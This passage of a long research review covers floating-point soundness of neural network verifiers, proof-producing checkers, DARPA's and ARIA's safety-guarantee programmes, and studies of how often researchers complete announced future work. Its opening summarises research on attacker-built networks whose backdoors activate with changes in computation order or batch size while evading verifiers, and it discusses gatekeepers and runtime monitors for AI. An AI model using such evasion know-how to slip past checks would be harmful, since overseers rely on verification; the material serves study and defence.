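None of the eight verifiers stayed sound when the environment changed. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder order test to luck, because those tools happened to use wider limits or a different order. Even a change in batch size could trigger the easy backdoor. With one popular library on a graphics processor, the network failed on single images but worked normally on batches of ten.

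These networks are the work of an attacker, and the hardest backdoor never opened in any environment they tried. The result is most worrying for someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary network the rounding errors are usually small. A textbook formula limits the error of a sum, in whatever order the computer adds, to

(n − 1) · u · S,

where n is the number of terms, u is the largest relative error of one rounding, and S is the total size of the terms, ignoring minus signs. For 1,000 terms with a total size of 100 in 32-bit arithmetic, this comes to about 0.006. For the three-digit sum above it comes to about 110, so a verifier that allowed for it would rightly refuse to certify an output of at least 5.

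In an ordinary network, a proof with a large margin therefore probably still holds when the order of operations changes, though errors build up from layer to layer and the formula does not cover a library that switches to a different algorithm. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound in practice. They expect that one will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. Another option is to run the network on whole numbers, where the order of addition does not affect the result as long as no total exceeds the largest number the computer can store.

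### Checking the program instead of the network

Engineers already have tools that analyse ordinary programs, including their rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight of them on 912 short C programs, which range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answer for nearly every program. For functions of one variable, for example, they could try every possible 32-bit input.

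With 15 minutes per program, 11 per cent of the verdicts were correct, 3 per cent were incorrect, and the rest were inconclusive. The share of incorrect verdicts is low because the tools rarely gave a definite answer. Of the 1,018 definite answers, 225 (22 per cent) were wrong.

Most of these errors were false alarms, which waste time but do not put an unsafe system into use. Only ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo, which returned just 34 "safe" verdicts in total. CBMC returned the most correct answers, 371, along with 121 false alarms. ESBMC returned 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, though all the researchers who ran the test also help develop ESBMC.

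The tools did best on single layers and functions. Of 296 programs containing networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools solved none. The researchers put the tools' upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons, which would include the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each. For now, an engineer can choose between verifiers that handle large networks but ignore rounding in the onboard computer, and program checkers that include the rounding but rarely finish.

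### Repairs

Developers do find and repair such bugs, as they did with auto_LiRPA. They have also repaired bugs in the program checkers. In 2022 and 2023, ESBMC contained a faulty algorithm that nobody noticed until the Manchester group released an earlier version of its benchmark. Wrong verdicts on the current benchmark then fell from 295 to none. Some verifiers now also test their own results. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the bounds it has calculated.

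Progress has not been steady. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. Even after a verifier is repaired, someone has to rerun the proofs that the faulty version produced, which requires knowing which version produced each proof.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A more lasting solution is to have the verifier produce a proof that can be checked independently. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but if the verifier reports only "proved", users have nothing to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou can write out a proof for a separate, much simpler program, the proof checker.

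The network from the start of this section illustrates what such a proof contains. A counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 would need y > 1.5. If x is zero or positive, then y = x and x ≤ 1, and together these give 1 > 1.5, which is impossible. If x is negative, then y = −x and x ≥ −1, which lead to the same contradiction. The proof is a tree with these two branches, and each branch lists the inequalities to combine and the multiplier for each. The checker only confirms that the branches cover every case and that each combination is impossible. It does not search, and it never needs to divide, which reduces rounding problems. If the verifier went wrong because of rounding, the check fails on that branch and the user gets a warning.

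The main obstacle is proof size, because a proof tree can need a huge number of branches. Nobody knows a method that always keeps the proofs reasonably short, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open problem in computer science. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that writing proofs uses a lot of memory and forces the verifier to switch off some of its shortcuts. It proposes a two-part proof, in which one part proves the property for a simplified network and the other proves that whatever holds for the simplified network also holds for the original.

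*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unneeded steps from proofs. Its best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time.

The checker must also be correct. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language for proofs about programs. It calculates exactly, which makes it slower. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified checker for such proofs. The paper notes that this checker does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts proof-producing verifiers to small networks. The PICID tool writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers,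 so users do not depend on a checker from the verifier's own developers. It produced proofs much faster than two existing tools.

An alternative is to prove that the verifier's own code is correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, did this for the part of a verifier called VeRAPAk that divides the inputs into smaller regions. Using the proof language Dafny, they proved that their model of the algorithm is correct and always finishes, but the proof does not cover the rest of the verifier. An error in the part they checked could leave some inputs unchecked, much like the coding error in Wu and colleagues' check of their aircraft model.

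Even a checked proof applies only to the network the verifier read from a file. If that is the exact network, the proof still does not cover rounding on the onboard computer. A checked proof does rule out false results from bugs like the one in auto_LiRPA. The organisers of the 2025 competition name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal, but under the 2026 rules a tool still earns ten points for answering "proved" unless someone produces a valid counterexample.

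## Two government programmes that promised guarantees

The promises in the last four sections came from research groups, which seldom set a date or a budget for what they promise. Government funders usually do, so readers can compare what they announced with what they later reported. Two of these funders set up whole programmes to produce guarantees for AI. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) planned Assured Autonomy for 2018 to 2022, with a focus on vehicles and drones. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027.

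### DARPA's goal and its deliverable

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy under a headline about guaranteeing the safety of autonomous systems that learn. It argued that testing alone could never be enough. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for bidders, programme manager Neema (2017) cited an estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles and 500 years. Researchers would instead develop design and analysis methods "in order to guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments".

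A footnote to that goal defines assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which is much weaker than a proof. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme page describes continual assurance, in which engineers give a provisional assurance when they design the system, then keep checking and updating it while the system operates. Although the headline offers a guarantee, DARPA promises to deliver a set of public software tools, not a proof for any particular vehicle.

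Neema did give figures for how far the methods should reach:

| | Before the programme | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that design-time methods can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing overhead of monitoring in operation | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
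| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth of that | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The slide labels these figures as illustrations, and bidders had to propose their own, so a team that missed them did not break a promise. The figures still show the scale DARPA had in mind. The three phases were to run from May 2018 to April 2022 and end with a final demonstration.

### A racing car in a corridor

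A DARPA contract funded an unusually frank test of how well a closed-loop proof holds up on a real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car by Lidar, verified them, and then drove the car. The University of Pennsylvania, where they worked, had a team in Assured Autonomy, but the car was not one of the vehicles in DARPA's own demonstrations.

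The car drove at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, along corridors joined by right-angled turns. Its state had two variables for position, one for speed and one for heading. The network received distances from the Lidar and returned a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The specification required a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the corridor to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one corner and get about halfway down the next corridor.

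Verisig, the group's closed-loop verifier, turns the network into equations of the same kind as those for the car and computes every state the combined system can reach. Lidar makes this hard for two reasons. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of several walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. A small uncertainty in heading can also cause a large uncertainty in the length of a ray, which is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle. If a wall is 0.75 metres away, a ray measures 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81, so one degree of uncertainty about the heading adds 47 centimetres of uncertainty to one of the network's inputs.

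A full scan has 1,081 rays, but Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that used only 21, and Verisig verified ten of them. To keep the bounds tight, they cut the starting strip into slices 2 to 5 millimetres wide and verified each slice separately. The average time per slice ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 hours across the networks. The longest total for one network was about 465 hours of computing, for 100 slices. About a tenth of the time was spent on the network, and most of the rest on the car and its Lidar. With 41 rays, Verisig verified 98 of 100 slices for one network before the researchers stopped the runs for the last two, and it failed to verify a larger network. With 61 rays, it verified nothing.

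They then drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions, ten times with each 21-ray network. They did this once with most of the reflective surfaces covered and once with the corridor as it was. Adding up their results gives these numbers of runs without a crash:

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Corridor unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

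The proofs cover every start in the strip, but with the verified networks in control, the car crashed in one run in ten under favourable conditions and in more than a third of runs in an ordinary corridor. With one of the networks, it crashed in all ten runs in the ordinary corridor. The specification required a gap of 0.3 metres, but a run counted as safe as long as the car did not hit a wall.

The proofs remain valid, but they assume that every Lidar ray returns the distance to the nearest wall. A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that the Lidar registers open space. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the same kinds of crash appeared, and one verified network stayed safe in only 24 per cent of runs.

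Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the real corridor resembles the model. Their data support this only in that verified networks mostly drove safely. In the covered corridor, the two unverified networks did at least as well, so passing verification did not distinguish good networks from bad ones. The difficulty of verification was a little more informative. In the unmodified corridor, the six networks from one training method, which all passed with the widest slices, were safe in 50 of 60 runs. The four verified networks from the other method, three of which needed narrower slices, were safe in 14 of 40.

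The paper postpones the guarantee for a controller that tolerates missing rays, leaving both training and verification to future work. It is honest about this and never presents the car as safe in the unmodified corridor. None of the works discussed here supplies the missing proof. Measured against DARPA's goal, the ten proofs are completed guarantees, but only for a reduced system with a fiftieth of the Lidar's rays, one corner and no sensor faults.

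### A taxiing aircraft without its camera

DARPA chose an aircraft for its official demonstrations. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), DARPA's report on the first phase, describes how teams from the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies worked with Boeing on an aircraft that had to follow a centre line and avoid obstacles while taxiing. They used a flight simulator and a small test aircraft. DARPA said the technologies were capable of "provably enhancing system safety" but did not state which property anyone had proved.

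DARPA's detailed descriptions are of monitors. In the live test, one monitor detected an obstacle and the aircraft steered around it. Another detected when the camera's picture was noisy or blocked, and the aircraft stopped until the picture cleared. The successful demonstration is evidence that these useful abilities work in the cases tried. A guarantee would need a proof that the monitor detects every dangerous picture in time.

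The centre-line task is the one from the first section, known in verification research as TaxiNet. To prove anything about the closed loop, researchers need to know which pictures the camera could take at each position, and no equation gives this. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, a survey partly funded by DARPA, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) wrote that the verification methods of the time could not handle control systems with perception components. They thought it unreasonable to expect a formal model of the surroundings, and wrote that at best there might be recorded data, realistic simulators and image-generating networks.

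A year later, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* took the last of these routes. It replaced the camera with the picture-generating network from the first section and joined that network to the controller. The pictures became an internal step of the combined network, so the verifier only had to handle a function from the aircraft's state to its steering angle.

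This was real progress on a problem that the survey had just called out of reach. But the TaxiNet guarantee, too, is complete only for a reduced system, because the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a certain shadow, a wet runway or a dirty lens, the proof does not cover an aircraft that encounters one. The racing car's Lidar model had the same weakness, and the researchers measured its consequences.

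The gap also matters for certification. Collins Aerospace, which led another team in the programme with Stanford University and others, explains that civil certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify a component's correct behaviour before anyone uses it. That assumption fails for a component that has to recognise a runway, because nobody has a complete specification for doing so correctly.

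DARPA intended continual assurance to deal with this problem. A proof holds while the camera behaves like its model, a monitor checks whether it still does, and a fallback such as stopping takes over if it does not. The arrangement is safe if the proof is correct, the monitor never misses a departure from the model, and the fallback is safe from wherever the aircraft is. Stopping is probably safe for a slow aircraft on an empty taxiway. It might also be safe for the racing car, but the car would first have to detect that the open space ahead was a reflection.

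### What DARPA has on record

The report on the first phase also covers a military off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle. HRL Laboratories had computer-checked proofs of safety for mathematical models of the off-road vehicle's learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from those models. The off-road vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles. The underwater vehicle inspected a structure on the seabed without a map. Neema said important work remained before any of these technologies could be put to real use.

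There is less public information after that. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an undated summary, lists a toolbox, workshops, publications, a community of researchers and a competition for neural network verifiers, but does not mention a vehicle with a proved guarantee. One of the contracts apparently took longer than planned. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government contracts, quotes the announcement of a $7.2 million award to Vanderbilt University, with completion expected in April 2022, but gives the contract's duration as six years and four months.

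No final evaluation of Assured Autonomy is easy to find, although DARPA may well have written one. The closest substitute is *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's call for bids for a successor programme. In it, DARPA credits Assured Autonomy, which it still called ongoing, with three results: verification tools that can explore a system's behaviour comprehensively, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for building safety cases.

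DARPA also said plainly what remained unsolved. The tools find faults in a learned component, but engineers can repair those faults only by retraining, which is not guaranteed to remove them. Monitors and fallbacks keep the system safe, DARPA wrote, but a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that the vehicle may fail to do its job. For example, an aircraft that stops whenever its camera picks up something unusual may never reach the runway. These complaints fit the racing car and TaxiNet well, although DARPA had a reason to stress the old programme's limits because it wanted money for a new one.

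DARPA delivered the tools it had promised. In these accounts, the safety guarantee in its headline exists only for reduced systems. None of them compares the final results with Neema's targets. The racing car had one network and four state variables, far fewer than even the 20 dimensions of the first phase.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA started from a bolder promise. In its publicity, ARIA likened the guarantees it wanted for AI to those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document by the programme's first director, states the kind of guarantee precisely:

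for every C in I, P(the system does something unsafe | C) ≤ p

Here C is a set of starting conditions, I is the family of all plausible ones, and p is a small probability that people have agreed to accept. Under one specification in the document, an AI controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

Like the aviation standards for ACAS X, this guarantee would allow some risk, but the upper limit on that risk would be proven.

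The proof was to come from a "gatekeeper", a process that allows an AI system to be used only after checking it. General-purpose AI models would help human experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. People would audit both. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A small, formally verified proof checker would accept or reject the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

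Most of the parts appear in earlier sections. Dalrymple names barrier certificates and the Alethe proof format among the forms a proof could take, and suggests using counterexamples in training. The difficulty is that the guarantee depends on the model of the grid, just as the racing car's guarantee depended on the model of its Lidar. To address this, Dalrymple proposes human auditing and monitors that check for data that do not fit the model.

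The programme had three parts, each aimed at a claim that sceptics make:

- The first would build a modelling language, software platform and proof checker, against the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety.
- The second would train a controller for a complex system in simulation and prove a limit on its risk. It also had to outperform controllers without a proof, against the claim that provably safe AI could not compete.
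- The third would get an organisation to use such a system in actual production, against the claim that nobody would adopt it.

The demonstrations also had a political aim, because countries that saw gatekeepers work might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind them. Dalrymple thought such an agreement could hold if the technology took less than 15 years to mature and delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

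### The plan changes

The plan was still intact in June 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning work in 2026 and 2027. Applicants needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA also planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026, finish the software platform by September 2027, and have deployable products or real pilots by the end of that year.

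Five months later ARIA cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A special team to teach models the necessary skills therefore seemed much less valuable, since general models would probably acquire many of them anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

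ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would not hold the planned second call for physical applications and would concentrate on cybersecurity. In addition to the argument from fast progress, it explained that it had wanted to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat service. That plan assumed that developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market, which ARIA now considered false.

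In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a second thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than the first thesis expected, so the £18 million went to a larger and faster effort on tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software, and later other systems, with proofs of correctness.

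Dalrymple said in the interview that ARIA started with cybersecurity because the programme needed to have an effect sooner and results come faster in information technology. The leading idea at the time was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There was also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

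### How good are ARIA's reasons?

The argument from AI progress is convincing for part of the cancelled work. Searching for proofs and drafting mathematical models are general skills, and a small organisation with £18 million would have struggled to stay ahead of the large AI companies. The argument is less convincing for the electricity grid controller that the second part of the programme was meant to train. Even with a better general model, somebody still has to model the grid, train the controller and find the proof that verifies it, and ARIA no longer has a dated plan for that work.

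The second reason is a judgement about politics, and nothing in the programme could test it. Neither reason is that the mathematics failed. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that guarantees of this kind are impossible, although it also means that the programme may end without showing that they are possible. (Researchers drop announced work for many reasons, and the next section compares them.)

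Cybersecurity is a reasonable choice for an agency that wants results by 2027, but it avoids the hardest part of the original promise. A firewall's specification might be that it never lets through a message that its rules forbid. Because messages and rules consist of bits, engineers can define this property exactly, without modelling weather, electricity demand or reflections from a wall. The HACMS precedent also concerns conventional software, and proofs about such software give engineers little help in verifying a neural network that controls a physical system. Ammann notes that even for conventional software, proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, which is the problem AI agents are supposed to solve.

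By December 2026, ARIA's original promises had reached different stages:

| Promise | Original date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation to do the machine-learning work | 2026–2027 | Dropped |
| A learned controller with a proved limit on its risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Within the programme | Dropped with the machine-learning work, with no new date |
| Products or pilots in two to four application areas | End of 2027 | Replaced by security-critical software with machine-checked proofs |
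| International agreement to rely on gatekeepers | Within 15 years | Replaced by the aim of a more resilient society |
| Modelling language, software platform and proof checker | September 2027 | Not yet due, and now broader |

It would be unfair to ARIA to count all five as failures, because the tools are not due until 2027. The verified software does not fulfil the third promise, since it concerns a different kind of system and a different property. The guarantees for AI in physical systems count as open in this report, because another group could still complete them and ARIA has not entirely given up on them. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and may open another call for applications in 2027.

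Some of the early work on applications also continues. ARIA let the projects from its first call run to their planned end and considered extending a few. One project, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The team is now working with industrial partners on systems to reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. ARIA does not report a proved guarantee from the project.

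ARIA has at least made its changes easy to follow by keeping the original thesis online beside the new one and marking the machine-learning track as cancelled on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. On the same page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call for such work. The new teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. If the attackers get in without breaking the proof, they will have shown that one of its assumptions does not hold, as the shiny surfaces did for the racing car.

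## How often computer scientists continue announced work, and why they stop

ARIA published its plans with dates and later published its reasons for changing them. A research group that defers a proof to future work seldom does either, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the proof has been abandoned or is still in progress. Several studies of computer science in general give a starting estimate of how often researchers do the work they announce, but none reports a rate for formal guarantees.

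### Following authors through their own citations

Wainer and Valle (2013), in *What happens to computer science research after it is published?*, took 100 journal articles and 100 conference papers and checked whether their authors had continued the work in later papers that cited them. They found no continuation for more than 70 per cent of the 200.

A self-citation does not prove a continuation, because authors also cite their old papers as background. *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers* (Mubin, Arsalan and Al Mahmud, 2017) reproduces some of the underlying figures. Forty-four of the conference papers and 51 of the journal articles had no self-citations. The other 105 papers had at least one, but at least 46 of them had no continuation.

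The 70 per cent is a share of papers, not of promises. Wainer and Valle point out that notes on future research are everywhere in computer science, but some of their 200 papers may have announced no further work, and others may have finished what they set out to do.

Mubin and his co-authors followed 546 work-in-progress papers published in 2010 and 2011 at two conferences, one on human-computer interaction and the other on human-robot interaction. Such papers are short reports of preliminary results, which conferences accept so that authors can get comments and develop the work. By May 2017, 243 of the papers (45 per cent) had received no later citation from their own authors, about the same share as among the finished papers that Wainer and Valle studied.

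They then read 131 self-citations of 74 papers. They judged 60 to be true extensions, 70 to be background and one to be a republication.

The share of papers that were continued cannot be found by multiplying these results, even though the product fits well with Wainer and Valle's result. The product is about 25 per cent, from the 55 per cent of papers that have a self-citation and the 46 per cent of self-citations that are extensions, but one paper can have many self-citations. Suppose ten papers have two self-citations each, and half of the 20 are extensions. The authors could have continued all ten papers, with one extension each, or only five, with two each. Given how self-citations were spread in 2011, the 60 extensions could belong to as few as seven of the 74 papers or as many as 60.

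Self-citations also miss some follow-ups. Mubin and colleagues took 75 papers without a self-citation, searched their authors' publication lists, and found a likely extension for 21. If the same share of Wainer and Valle's 95 papers without a self-citation had a follow-up, their figure of 70 per cent would fall to about 57. That correction is probably too large, because Mubin and colleagues studied work-in-progress papers. Authors may often reuse the text of such papers, so they have less reason to cite them than full papers.

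### Matching plans to later papers

A follow-up paper may do none of the work its authors had announced, so measuring how often promises are kept requires matching each statement about future work to later papers. Teufel (2017), in *Do "Future Work" sections have a purpose?*, considered what a program would need to do this. It would have to follow citations, recognise the same idea in different words, and draw inferences. For example, "did not manage to verify" implies that the researchers tried, whereas "did not verify" does not.

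Teufel also wanted the program to judge how concrete a plan is. Authors who say they will test their algorithm on a standard benchmark will probably do it, while those who write about installing models in "real world applications" may not intend to. Dawson and colleagues' plan falls between these, since they hoped to revisit rigorous verification but gave no method or date. Teufel suspected that authors forget many of these ideas almost as soon as the paper is out, and admitted having written some like that.

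Li and Yan (2019), in *Using a keyword extraction pipeline to understand concepts in future work sections*, extracted statements about future work but did not trace what happened to them. Neither did Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025), who used language models in *FutureGen* to extract statements and write new ones. The method in *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) links a paper's limitation to a later paper that tries to address it. But it discards every limitation without such a response, so it cannot measure how often later papers try to address them.

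Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024), in *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, checked by hand whether later publications carried out the future work proposed in papers from a conference on usable security and privacy. The 27 papers from 2019 contained 129 statements about future work. One researcher went through 978 later publications that cited these papers, and counted a statement as carried out only if the later authors also acknowledged it. Eight of the 129 statements (6 per cent) qualified.

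The acknowledgement rule makes this a low estimate. At least one later paper did what a 2019 paper had suggested but did not acknowledge it, and many others dealt with similar topics. In another eight of the 129 statements, the authors said they would do the work themselves, and none of those plans qualified. But even if authors carried out 31 per cent of such plans, a sample of only eight would include no successes about one time in 20.

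### 72,070 statements and a language model

The largest attempt so far is close to the system Teufel imagined. In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 72,070 statements from 23,113 papers on natural language processing from 1979 to 2025. For each statement, they collected later papers that cited the source, plus up to five with similar content. They then used the language model to classify, from each candidate's abstract, whether the work carried out the proposal fully, partly or not at all.

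They found at least a partial follow-up for 50 per cent of the statements. Half of these follow-ups appeared within about two years.

The 50 per cent figure is very uncertain because people disagree about what counts as a follow-up. Two annotators checked 200 of the model's verdicts, including 50 near misses that the model had rejected. One annotator rejected all 50, while the other accepted 46 per cent of them. The stricter annotator agreed with only 73 per cent of the model's positive verdicts, so Boriceanu and colleagues multiply 50 per cent by 73 per cent to get a cautious estimate of 37 per cent. This corrects for follow-ups that the model wrongly credited but not for any that it missed. The search found no candidate for 16 per cent of statements, and these count as not followed up.

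The standard for a follow-up is also much lower than the standard for a completed guarantee. A single partial match is enough, so the spacecraft proof by Zhang and colleagues might well count as a follow-up to the verification that Dawson and colleagues postponed, although it concerns a different network and task.

Two of the breakdowns suggest that researchers follow up on postponed guarantees less often than average. They followed up on 45 per cent of statements about fixing a limitation of the paper, a category that usually includes missing proofs, compared with 66 per cent of proposed applications. Defence against adversarial attacks had the lowest rate of 14 themes, at 37 per cent, and is the theme closest to neural network verification, where robustness is a standard property to prove.

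Of the statements with a follow-up, only 5.3 per cent had one by an original author. That is 2.7 per cent of all statements, far below the share of papers that Wainer and Valle found continued. Both results can be true because a group can continue its research without doing the specific work it listed. The 2.7 per cent is also probably too low. The program matched authors by name, and it may have counted only the earliest follow-up, as it did when comparing conferences, in which case it missed groups that followed up on their own work after someone else had.

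### Promises with a deadline

Authors also make promises to reviewers, usually to improve the paper before its final version is due. Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used language models to extract these promises from authors' replies and look for the results in the final papers. They found that authors had kept 76 per cent of 84,739 promises at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and 73 per cent of 4,320 at EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference.

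These rates look much better than the others, but they are hard to trust. The model was instructed to count "We have added" as a promise, although it describes work already done. It was also instructed to count "We push this to future work", which an author can keep by writing one sentence. Chen and Gurevych put the models' accuracy at about 75 per cent, so the models' errors could account for much of the quarter of promises classed as unkept.

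Missing experiments were the most common broken promise at both ICLR and EMNLP. Missing proofs made up 2.8 per cent of the broken promises at ICLR and 0.9 per cent at EMNLP. Chen and Gurevych do not report how many proofs authors had promised, so these low shares do not show that authors usually deliver proofs.

| Study | What it counted | Who had to do the work | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wainer and Valle | 200 papers | An original author | Under 30% |
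| Suray and colleagues | 129 statements | Anyone who cited the paper and acknowledged the idea | 6% |
| Boriceanu and colleagues | 72,070 statements | Anyone, at least in part | 50%, or 37% on the cautious estimate |
| Boriceanu and colleagues | The same statements | An original author, at least in part | 2.7% |
| Chen and Gurevych | 89,059 promises to reviewers | The authors, before the final version | 73–76% |

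The third row is the most relevant to a postponed guarantee, since anyone may complete a proof. But that row also counts partial results, so 37 to 50 per cent is better treated as a generous starting point than as a forecast. The last row suggests that people are more likely to keep a promise when the deadline is near and they know who will read the result, although many of those promises, such as rewording a paragraph, were also easy to keep.

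### Why authors announce work

None of these studies asked authors why they announced work that they did not do, so the explanations are mostly informed opinion.

One reason researchers announce future work is to stake a claim to it. *Why academics announce plans for research that might never happen*, an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, cites a 1971 guide to scientific writing by Vernon Booth, who warned that a stated plan may be meant to keep others off the author's territory. Roger Watt, a reader of the essay, compared two ways of admitting that a study covered only women. An author can ask readers to bear this in mind, or can say that a follow-on study will address it, which also tells other researchers not to bother.

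Suray and colleagues suggest the same motive, and also the opposite one, that authors keep their plans vague so that nobody else can do the work first. Their data fit the second motive better. Authors declared a plan of their own in only eight of the 129 statements, while 31 statements were too broad or ambiguous to contain either a research objective or a method. However, vague wording also has other causes, including haste.

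Reviewers are another cause. The essay suggests that an author may promise to fix a defect later to get the paper published now. One reader who tried to leave out the future-work section said reviewers kept insisting on it, and another said journal editors often ask for one. Chen and Gurevych believe many authors make promises to persuade reviewers. They counted nearly 12 promises per paper at ICLR but did not test whether promises improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

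The habit of announcing future work is much older than modern peer review. The essay quotes experimenters from about 350 years ago who hoped to be "more exact" the next time.

### Why they stop

The best-documented reason for postponing a guarantee is that the proof was too hard. Wei and colleagues used smaller networks because their solver could not handle the full-size ones, and Yang and colleagues reported that the corrected code for the aircraft model could not finish training. Studies of computer science in general contain little about this problem, because authors can usually run an experiment they promised, even if the result is disappointing, but may find that a proof they promised does not exist.

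There is also good evidence that research groups lose knowledge when members leave. Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, tried to obtain the code behind 601 papers and wrote to authors when they could not find it. One group replied that only a student who had since left knew how to operate the system. Others had lost their code in a disk crash or had never cleaned it up for release. These are reasons for not sharing code rather than for not finishing research, but a group that can no longer run its own system would struggle to verify it.

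Other figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In the data behind *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022), 46 per cent of authors had published only one paper. Mubin and colleagues could find no extension for 14 human-robot papers, and they found that at least five of these had students as first authors. They did not report the share of student authors among the extended papers, and they call their explanations speculation.

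Work may also stop when a grant ends, but none of these studies measured this. ARIA's change of plan is different because the funder cancelled the work before it began.

Lack of credit is a common complaint. In *Repeatability, Reproducibility and Rigor in Systems Research*, Vitek and Kalibera argue that the pressure to publish new ideas ever faster discourages careful work. This is an opinion about computer systems research, which includes the embedded systems that run many controllers, but the rules for checking code are consistent with it. Collberg and Proebsting counted 19 conferences that had evaluated authors' code and data by January 2016. Taking part was voluntary, and the outcome did not affect whether a paper was accepted. At one of these conferences in 2014, evaluators received submissions for 20 of the 52 accepted papers, and 12 passed. A column in ACM Queue's *The Kollected Kode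 Vicious* makes the same complaint about the badges that now mark such papers, which are also not required for publication.

Even if these evaluations were compulsory, they would not reward a group for going back to verify a three-year-old network, because they assess the code for new papers. The Lyapunov researchers avoided this problem by making verification part of each new method, so the proof helped them publish.

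Page limits are a weaker excuse for leaving out full proofs than they once were. *PACM* (2015), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, complained that most theory papers never went on from a conference to a journal, and that authors lacked "the proper incentives" to write up full proofs. But a reader replied that leading theory conferences already required full proofs, in an appendix of any length if necessary. Machine learning has a similar rule. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) includes a conference checklist on which authors must state whether they give a "complete (and correct) proof" of each theoretical result. The paper answers yes and explains that the full proofs are in the appendix for lack of space.

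The checklist misses papers whose theorem assumes a valid certificate but whose experiments use an unverified one. Their authors can truthfully answer "yes" because the theorem has a complete proof. Authors who state no theorem and only report that the controller was safe in simulation can answer "not applicable".

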